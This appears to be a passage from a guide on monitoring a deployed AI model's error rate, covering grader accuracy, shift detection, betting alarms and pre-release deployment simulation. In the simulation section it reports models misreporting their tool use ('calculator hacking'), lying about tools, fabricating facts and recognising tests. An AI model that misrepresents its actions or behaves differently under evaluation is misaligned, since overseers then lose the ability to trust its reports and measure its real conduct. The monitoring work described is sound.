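Developers often report a grader's rate of agreement with people. When OpenAI checked its factual-error grader in 2025, people judged only claims that the grader had extracted from the responses, so the 75% agreement rate doesn't cover errors in claims it failed to extract. An agreement rate also doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms. On the answers the assistant gave, a grader that passed everything would agree with people 98% of the time and find no failures.

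Graders can miss most failures and still have high overall accuracy. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to check feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

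A grader with 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity would be almost useless to the shop, because it would flag 4.4% of answers at a failure rate of 2% and only 4.8% at 4%. The grader with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity would flag 4.5% and 6.1% at those rates.

Combining several graders helps somewhat. A majority vote of all 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues rejected any feedback that at least four models flagged, they caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. These models are now old, and judging feedback on code is harder than checking a returns policy against the shop's documents, so current graders may do much better on the shop's task.

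Newer graders still vary widely. Choi and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. A Rogan-Gladen correction would have needed fewer human labels than a direct audit in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none of the pairings on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using its grades would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit with the same precision. Choi and colleagues assumed unlimited automatic grades and didn't test PPI++, which can do better by giving a weak grader little weight.

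Some of an automatic grader's disagreement with people occurs because people disagree with each other. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, recommend grouping answers by how much the human graders agree, then comparing the automatic grader with one person whose judgement is left out of the group's verdict. If people agree on only 80% of the difficult answers, a grader that also reaches 80% is doing as well as a person. The shop may then need a clearer criterion more than a better grader.

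Graders can also favour longer answers or answers from their own model family, two biases that *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives as examples. If length affects the assistant's grader, the company can measure sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, correct each group's failure rate, and average the corrected rates, with each group weighted by its share of traffic.

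The grader's sensitivity should be measured on failures from answers that customers received. Withheld failures are easier to collect, since 40% of withheld answers are wrong, but the grader may also recognise them more easily. Suppose it catches 80% of withheld failures but only 50% of confident failures that pass the threshold. It would flag 3.94% of the given answers, and a correction based on 80% sensitivity would give an estimated failure rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 2%.

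## Detecting when the threshold has stopped working

A threshold can fail without any change in how many queries the assistant answers. Suppose the shop in the example raises its minimum order for free delivery from £30 to £50, and nobody updates the assistant's documents. Of the 800 answers it gives per 1,000 queries, 64 quote the old amount. The change makes those answers wrong, but their confidence scores stay the same because neither the questions nor the documents have changed. Together with the 16 answers that were already wrong, they raise the selective error rate from 2% to (16 + 64) / 800 = 10%, while coverage stays at 80%.

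New topics and new users can also make the threshold unreliable. If the shop starts selling phones, the assistant may apply the laptop rules to them with high confidence. If customers start writing in Tamil, accuracy may fall faster than confidence, as it did in Du and colleagues' multilingual tests.

The abstention rate is easy to track from the log, but a steady rate is not evidence that the answers are still right. The rate doesn't change when the new errors are confident, as in the free-delivery case. It can also stay steady because opposite changes cancel out. For example, a sale might bring many easy questions about opening hours and many hard ones about a new product, leaving the rate about the same. A jump in the rate is worth looking into, though it can have a harmless cause, such as more customers sending messages too vague to answer.

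### Estimating the error rate without new labels

The scores themselves contain more information than the abstention rate. There are three simple ways to turn them into an estimated error rate for new traffic, using only the old labelled queries and the new scores:

- **Average confidence:** 1 − mean score on the new queries
- **Difference of confidences:** old error rate + (old mean score − new mean score)
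- **Average thresholded confidence (ATC):** the share of new queries that score below u, where u is chosen so that the share of old queries below it equals the old error rate

Average confidence treats the scores as true probabilities. The mean of the assistant's 1,000 test scores is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.936, which gives a predicted error rate of 6.4%. The true error rate, including withheld answers, was 9.6%.

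Difference of confidences assumes that the scores will stay too high by the same amount. If the mean score falls from 0.936 to 0.90 next month, the method predicts an error rate of 9.6% + 3.6% = 13.2%.

ATC sets its cut-off so that 96 of the 1,000 test queries score below it, because 96 answers were wrong. Suppose that cut-off is 0.73. If 140 of the next 1,000 queries score below 0.73, ATC estimates an error rate of 14%. This assumes that the number of queries below the cut-off will keep matching the number of wrong answers, not that those 140 answers are the wrong ones. The cut-off is separate from the threshold of 0.8 that decides which answers customers see, but both work badly when many scores are tied.

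A company that cares about the selective error rate should apply these formulas only to the released answers. Those answers had a mean score of 0.99 and an error rate of 2%, so if the mean falls to 0.98, difference of confidences predicts an error rate of 3%. This prediction is rough even when nothing else has changed, because the 2% is based on only 16 failures.

### How well the estimates work

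*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced difference of confidences and tested it on image classifiers, using images that differed in natural ways from the training photographs, such as sketches and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave estimates that were wrong by 23 percentage points on average. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced this error to 9.2 points, and the subtraction above reduced it to 7.2. A version that also used artificially corrupted images to learn how far accuracy falls for a given drop in confidence reduced it to 5.0.

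All of these estimates failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected because classifiers mislabel them. Average confidence was off by 48 points, and the best version of difference of confidences was off by 39. Confident errors make this kind of estimate unreliable, as they do a threshold.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced ATC and compared it with the earlier methods, again mostly on images. Two of their datasets were text, which they classified with DistilBERT, a small language model that is now very old. These are some of their average errors in percentage points, after temperature scaling:

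| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments (text) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Pictures of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Pictures of living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC is the most accurate of the three throughout, but its error nearly triples when the pictures show subgroups that were absent from training. For the shop, the equivalent would be adding a new product line, which is when it would most want a good estimate. Even ATC's 1.6-point error on Amazon reviews would be large for a company trying to detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

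### Why no estimate works for every change

In the free-delivery case, all three methods give the same estimates as before the change. Average confidence still predicts an error rate of 6.4%, and the other two predict 9.6%. The true rate over all 1,000 queries has risen to 16%. A better formula wouldn't help, because the queries, the model's answers and the scores are the same as last week, and only the correct answers have changed.

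Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a company knows everything about its old labelled data and its new queries except the right answers to the new queries. It can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new queries only if its assumptions about the change allow only one relationship between those queries and their right answers. Without such assumptions, no single method can work for every change.

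The problem remains even when the company has narrowed the change down to two simple possibilities. Take a program that sorts customers' messages into refund requests and exchange requests, and guesses "refund" for short messages and "exchange" for long ones. Its old test data look like this:

| | Wants a refund | Wants an exchange | Program's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 short messages | 450 | 50 | 10% |
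| 500 long messages | 150 | 350 | 30% |

This month, 62.5% of messages are short, up from 50%. Customers may be writing more briefly, with a short message as likely as before to be a refund request. The error rate would then be 0.625 × 10% + 0.375 × 30% = 17.5%, down from 20%. Alternatively, more customers may want refunds, while 75% of refund requests are still short. The new share of short messages would then imply that 80% of customers want refunds. The program gets 25% of refund requests and 12.5% of exchange requests wrong, so the error rate would be 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 12.5% = 22.5%. The unlabelled messages are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell whether the program has become better or worse.

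Later methods work under narrower conditions, which the better papers state. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that fits a separate correction or cut-off for each class the model can predict, then averages several estimates. On three image-classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Separate corrections help because a single correction tends to leave the model overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. A shop could try fitting a separate correction or cut-off for each topic.

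MOVAL is meant for changes in how images are produced, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues advise users to make sure the population is similar and the definition of a correct label hasn't changed. The phones break the first condition, and the free-delivery case breaks the second. For severe changes, Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample of the new data to check the estimate.

### Telling new customers from broken data

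Sometimes the company can supply the missing assumption by recording what has gone wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because their listening records failed to load, which is unrelated to whether they will leave.

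They tested two existing estimates. Reweighting gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones, which is right if the customers have changed. Matching pairs each new record with an old customer and reuses the old outcome, which is right if only the records have changed. These are the average errors in the model's estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1:

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Matching |
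|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to load for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The wrong estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had happened. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both kinds of change on the old labelled data. They copy the known data faults, reweight the customers using fields the faults didn't touch, and run the model again. When data were missing on top of a change in customers, the error in estimated accuracy for the subscriber model was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The method still missed a sharp drop in week 8 of a twelve-week example, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled for reasons it didn't reproduce.

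Unlike these models, the shop's assistant writes free text, but a rise in its hesitant answers is just as ambiguous. Customers could be asking harder questions, or the assistant's document search could be failing. The company can often tell which if the log records whether each search succeeded and how old the retrieved document was.

### What tests on language models add

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story. It changed the data in four ways: new subject areas, different proportions of each right answer, requests that no option covered, and altered lists of options. When only the proportions changed, detectors based on confidence or text similarity missed the change. A test that compared how often the model chose each option with its usual frequencies caught 95% to 99% of these cases,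 using windows of 50 queries and no labels. For the shop, this suggests counting the topics of the assistant's answers as well as watching its scores.

A detected change may still be harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) altered images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digits sideways looked the least serious to a human eye but reduced the classifier's accuracy most. Saeed and colleagues found a related problem with language models, where some queries far from the old data were easy and some familiar-looking ones produced confident errors. They therefore left distance from the old data out of their confidence score.

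The choice of score also affects how well a threshold holds up after a change. According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), scores trained on labelled queries reflect which kinds of question are easy, which doesn't carry over to new kinds. The average token probability was as good or better on familiar queries and much better after a change. But it isn't always reliable. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14 when the correction was fitted on one group of languages and tested on another, compared with 0.08 for the paper's own agreement-based method.

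A company can run label-free estimates every day, and a large change in one is a good reason to grade some answers early. But there is little evidence on how accurate these estimates are for current models' free-form answers, so the company should not rely on them to show that its error rate is still within a limit.

### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

Suppose the shop instead has someone grade 20 randomly chosen released answers a day, and wants to know as soon as the selective error rate goes above 5%. Running a significance test every week at the 5% level would probably cause a false alarm within a year if the true rate stayed exactly at the limit. Each test would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so with new answers every week, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%.

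Testing more often produces more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reran an ordinary test on a rolling window each time a new observation arrived, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing changed. In 60 streams with a real change, 16 of the alarms came before the change.

Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests would fix the false alarms, but it treats the tests as unrelated when they mostly reuse the same data. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this makes the alarm much less sensitive than it needs to be.

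A confidence sequence solves the problem more efficiently. An ordinary 95% lower bound is above the true error rate at most 5% of the time for one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new lower bound L after every graded answer, with a stronger promise:

P(L is ever above the true error rate) ≤ δ

The company can therefore look after every answer for as long as it likes and stop whenever it wants. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn this into an alarm:

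1. Choose a limit. It can be a fixed error rate, or an upper bound on the error rate at launch plus a tolerance.
2. Grade random released answers as they arrive and update the lower bound.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound goes above the limit.

For the assistant, the 95% upper bound at launch was 3.0%, based on 16 failures in 800 answers. Adding a tolerance of two percentage points gives a limit of 5%. Because the launch bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the total chance of a false alarm is up to 10%. If the limit is instead fixed at 5% without using the launch bound, that chance is only the 5% allowed for the confidence sequence.

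### An alarm for a 5% limit

One way to build this alarm is to place an imaginary bet that the error rate is above 5%. Start with a stake of 1 and update it after each graded answer:

- if the answer is wrong, multiply the stake by 2
- if the answer is right, multiply it by 18/19, or about 0.947
- if the stake reaches 20, raise the alarm

If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long it runs. If the error rate is below 5%, the stake tends to shrink and a false alarm is even less likely. Making a similar bet against every possible limit gives the confidence sequence. Its lower bound is the smallest limit for which the stake has not yet reached 20.

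The next table shows the stake if failures arrive at exactly the expected rate, before and after the change in the delivery terms:

| Answers graded | Failures at 10% | Stake | Failures at 2% | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.9 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 150 | 15 | 22 | 3 | 0.003 |

At 20 answers a day, the alarm would come about a week after the change. Real failures come less evenly, so the alarm could take half or twice as long.

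*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that alarms of this kind detect larger increases in the error rate sooner. If the error rate rose to 20%, about 31 answers would be enough. If it rose only to 7%, this bet would usually fail to trigger the alarm, because doubling the stake after each wrong answer is too aggressive for such a small increase. A gentler bet, which multiplies the stake by 1.4 for a wrong answer and 0.979 for a right one, would need about 800 answers. Software can adjust the size of the bet as it goes, provided each bet depends only on earlier answers.

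The table assumes the bet starts when the delivery terms change. If the assistant has already run for 400 graded answers at a 2% error rate, the stake has shrunk to less than a millionth of its starting value. After the change, it would take about 900 more answers, or six weeks, to reach 20. Alarms based on the average error rate since launch have the same weakness, because months of good answers dilute the bad ones. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which monitors calibration instead of errors, reports that its alarm can also be slow after a long stable period. That alarm may also go off when calibration improves, so the company would have to check whether calibration got better or worse.

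Starting a new bet each month limits the delay. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%, each of the 12 bets is allowed a twelfth of that chance, which raises the alarm level from 20 to 240. A jump to 10% at the start of a month then takes about 265 answers, or 13 days, to detect. A jump in the middle of a month may not be detected until the next bet is running. Monthly bets still seem worthwhile for a system that the company expects to run for years.

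### Using an automatic grader in the alarm

An automatic grader can shorten the wait for an alarm if human labels correct its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic and human labels using prediction-powered inference, the method used earlier to correct a grader's count. The test used a small, old model answering questions, with one human label and 15 automatic ones at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate since the start crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with the automatic labels and around step 530 without them.

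The gain was modest for 15 extra grades per step, and better graders helped more. The alarm came at step 509 on average with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the grader, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. In a separate test on images, a monitor that used no human labels never raised the alarm, even though the error rate had gone above the limit.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library with a similar monitor for weekly batches. The monitor's guarantee is approximate and holds only when each batch has enough human labels for the estimate to follow a bell curve. At a 2% error rate, a batch of 50 labels contains one failure on average, which is too few, but the betting alarm is valid from the first label.

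If the supplier of the grading model updates it, the measured error rate can jump although the assistant is unchanged. Li detects this with a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. The current grader repeatedly re-marks answers from this set, and a second betting alarm detects changes in how much it disagrees with the people. The assistant cannot affect these old answers, so a change must come from the grader. The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs where the grading model changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter grading prompt had set off the main alarm. When both alarms go off close together, the rule attributes the change to the grader, but the assistant may have got worse as well, so the company should still have people check some recent answers.

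Li also found that a single alarm for all topics can miss a problem in one of them. When quality fell mildly in one topic, the pooled alarm never went off, whether the stronger model graded 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, but separate alarms for each topic caught the drop. With five topics, each alarm gets a fifth of the false-alarm allowance, so the level that triggers it rises from 20 to 100. For agents that work in steps, *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same kind of alarm after each document search or tool call, and after each batch of finished tasks.

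### Choosing a response

An alarm shows that the error rate is too high but not why. The company should next sort the recent failures by topic, score and date, and grade more answers wherever they cluster. The right response depends mostly on whether the failures still have lower scores than the right answers:

| What the failures look like | Response |
|---|---|
| Lower scores than right answers, but above the threshold | Raise the threshold now, then recalibrate |
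| High scores, in one topic | Abstain on that topic until someone fixes the cause |
| High scores, in many topics | Withdraw the system |

Raising the threshold is the quickest response, and the company can prepare it before launch. Saeed and colleagues set one threshold on ordinary data and another on two deliberately different datasets, then switch to the stricter one after an alarm. No guarantee covers changes that neither set contains. The error rate exceeded its 10% limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on changed data when the certified threshold was applied to a learned score, and in 5 to 15 when it was applied to the model's highest option probability.

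Switching to the assistant's stricter threshold would make the free-delivery problem slightly worse if all 64 outdated answers score above it. Before, 600 answers passed that threshold and two of them were wrong. Now 66 of the 600 would be wrong, an error rate of 11%, compared with 10% at the lower threshold.

**Abstaining on a topic** works much better here. If the assistant passes those 64 delivery questions to a person, it gives 736 answers, 16 of them wrong. The selective error rate returns to 2.2%, and coverage falls only from 80% to 74%. Correcting the document should then let the assistant answer delivery questions again.

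It is not always obvious which fault to fix first. In one week of the music-service example, a failed table lookup affected many customers, but fixing it would have helped little, while a changed list of payment types did far more harm. In another week, refreshing some outdated listening records would have lowered the model's F1 score. The company should test a repair on labelled queries before assuming it will help.

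**Recalibrating** makes sense when the scores still rank answers well but no longer match the error rate, for instance after customers begin asking about phones. The company needs new labels from current traffic to refit the correction and certify a new threshold. It should not reuse the answers that set off the alarm, because alarms are most likely after an unlucky run of failures, so the error rate among those answers tends to be higher than the true rate.

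**Withdrawing the system** is the safest choice when confident failures are spread across topics or nobody can find their cause. At a 10% selective error rate, the assistant gives 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones per 1,000 queries. Its score is 720 − 80L, where L is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. If L is above 9, the score is negative, and the shop does better to send every query to a person until a new threshold qualifies.

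## Estimating the failure rate of a new model before release

Suppose the company replaces the invented assistant's model with a newer one. The new model gets 930 of the 1,000 test queries right, up from 904, but gives higher scores to its wrong answers. With the threshold still at 0.8, it releases 920 answers, 46 of them wrong. The selective error rate rises from 2% to 5%, even though the new model is more accurate.

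The old failure rate was measured on answers that the new model may not give, and the old threshold depends on what a score of 0.8 meant for the old model. Post-training can change that meaning, and so can other differences between models. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* summarises research in which larger models and longer pretraining tend to go with better calibration. A new prompt can also change what a score means. It did when Salem and colleagues told a model to reason step by step, and a few hundred new labels were enough to reset the threshold. A more formal prompt hardly changed the error rate.

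You can't see a model's overconfidence in the log, even when it is large. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, one group of answers had a mean confidence of 0.95, but only 72.2% of them were right.

### Replaying old conversations with the new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a model that users don't have yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

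1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations, with identifying details removed. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions, have an automatic grader check every reply, and use the share of replies that show each behaviour as its forecast.
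5. After release, run the same grader on live replies and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all since superseded. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments and some other traffic, so the rates apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

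There was one known case of new misbehaviour for the search to find. In this case, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The search would have caught it before release, but catching one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others the search would catch.

### How accurate the forecasts were

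These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model's live rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

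OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on disallowed content whose rate in production had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model passed the whole test, so the test could not show a change. Without those three cases,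 the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

The simulation had less of an advantage over reusing the previous model's rate. Its estimate was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but on average it was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, so it makes sense to look at both estimates and investigate the behaviours where they differ most.

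The researchers also revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, once they had improved the simulation but before they looked at the live results. Neither the original nor the revised forecasts were significantly more accurate than using the previous model's rate as the forecast.

Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 helped locate the source of the errors. The resulting failure rates should have matched the model's live rates, so any large gap had to come from the replay. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

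OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with one of an earlier model, so that errors common to both cancel out. This method would have improved the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. Replays gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 gives about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's live rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. But the same method would have made the sexual content forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the live rate was 110.

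### What 466 violations per million means

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), which includes an early forecast of this kind, estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, leaving 466 violations per million outputs. On prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the same model complied only 79.0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). That would be 210,000 violations per million, about 450 times as many.

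The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected the failure rate in production to be lower because other safeguards stop some replies. Williams and colleagues later measured a rate of 634 per million in production.

An automatic grader's false flags can account for much of a rate this small. Suppose the grader flags 466 outputs in a million and catches every real violation:

| Good outputs wrongly flagged | False flags | Real violations |
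|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 466 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 366 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 250 | 216 |
| About 1 in 2,150 | 466 | 0 |

The shop's grader, with 97% specificity, would raise about 30,000 false flags per million. The correction used earlier for live traffic needs an accurate false-flag rate, which is hard to get here. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 good outputs with no false flags. Having people check the flagged outputs is easier. If they confirm 280 of the 466, the estimate falls to 280 per million, plus any violations the grader missed.

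OpenAI has found in its own tests that the grader sometimes flags acceptable responses. GPT-5.5 scored lower in the hate category on the difficult prompts because the grader penalised it for translating hateful text, which the policy allows. OpenAI also suspects that removing identifying details from conversations causes the grader to flag invented facts where there are none. Forecast and live rates can match closely despite such errors, because the same grader produces both.

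Rates from different system cards are not comparable. OpenAI estimated harassment at 560 per million for GPT-5.5 and 86 per million for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it changed its simulation between the two estimates. When it compared the models directly, it found no significant change in harassment.

### Whether public conversations can replace private ones

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of 19 behaviours with those in live traffic.

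Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Williams and colleagues found that the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat has little work of that kind, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made predictions of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

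An outsider can use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones in ordinary chat, but it can't replace private traffic when the exact rate matters. The shop has no reason to use it, because its own logs contain the questions its customers ask.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay stops after one reply. If the new assistant asks "Which laptop did you buy?", there is no customer to answer, so the company can't see whether the conversation would have ended well. OpenAI's early experiments with several turns didn't meaningfully improve its forecasts. But its graders judged only the last reply, so the results don't show how often whole conversations fail.

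Tool calls are harder to replay because a model under test must not take real actions, such as issuing refunds. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. For coding agents, it gave this simulator the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge then had to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. Guessing would give 50%.

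In September 2026, OpenAI used such a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In 9.6% of the runs, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The gap between the models stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks where either showed such signs.

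There is some evidence that these forecasts hold up for agents. The simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

Traffic also changes after a release, since a more capable model may attract harder requests. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations. Replays will still miss very rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect its own to measure any that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

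### Resetting the threshold with replayed queries

OpenAI's forecasts can't set the shop's threshold, because the 20 behaviours mostly concern misconduct. Even "fabricated facts" covers only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. An assistant that quotes the 30-day returns rule from an outdated document would not count. The forecasts also contain no confidence scores, so the company has to add both scores and grades for correctness:

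1. Draw 1,500 recent queries at random, including those the old assistant withheld.
2. Run the new model on them with the prompt, documents, reasoning setting and scoring method that it will use after release. Save every answer with its score.
3. Grade every answer against an up-to-date reference. An old grade still applies only if the new answer means the same as the old one and the facts haven't changed.
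4. Use 500 of the graded answers to correct the scores and the other 1,000 to certify a threshold.
5. Replay the old model on the same queries. If its failure rate differs clearly from the rate in recent audits, the replay is probably at fault.

Estimating a failure rate of 2% takes far fewer queries than forecasting harassment, because the failures are more common. A rate of 2% is 20,000 per million, about 43 times the rate OpenAI forecast for harassment.

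The old model wrote the replies that come before a follow-up question. If one of them gave the wrong deadline, the new model may repeat it. The company should compare the failure rate on follow-ups with the rate on opening questions, which have no earlier replies.

Suppose the new model's scores need no correction, and the company tests 20 candidate thresholds with a 5% limit and 95% confidence, as before. These are two of them:

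| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Clopper-Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 920 | 46 | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.9 | 820 | 14 | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The old threshold fails, but a threshold of 0.9 passes. At 0.9, the new model gives customers 806 right answers per 1,000 queries, up from 784 with the old model, and slightly fewer wrong answers.

The certificate holds only if live queries resemble the replayed ones, so the shop should first send a small share of its traffic to the new model and grade 400 of the released answers. If the replay was accurate, about 7 will be wrong. If 20 are wrong, the shop should return to the old model and its threshold while it finds out why the replay underestimated the failure rate.
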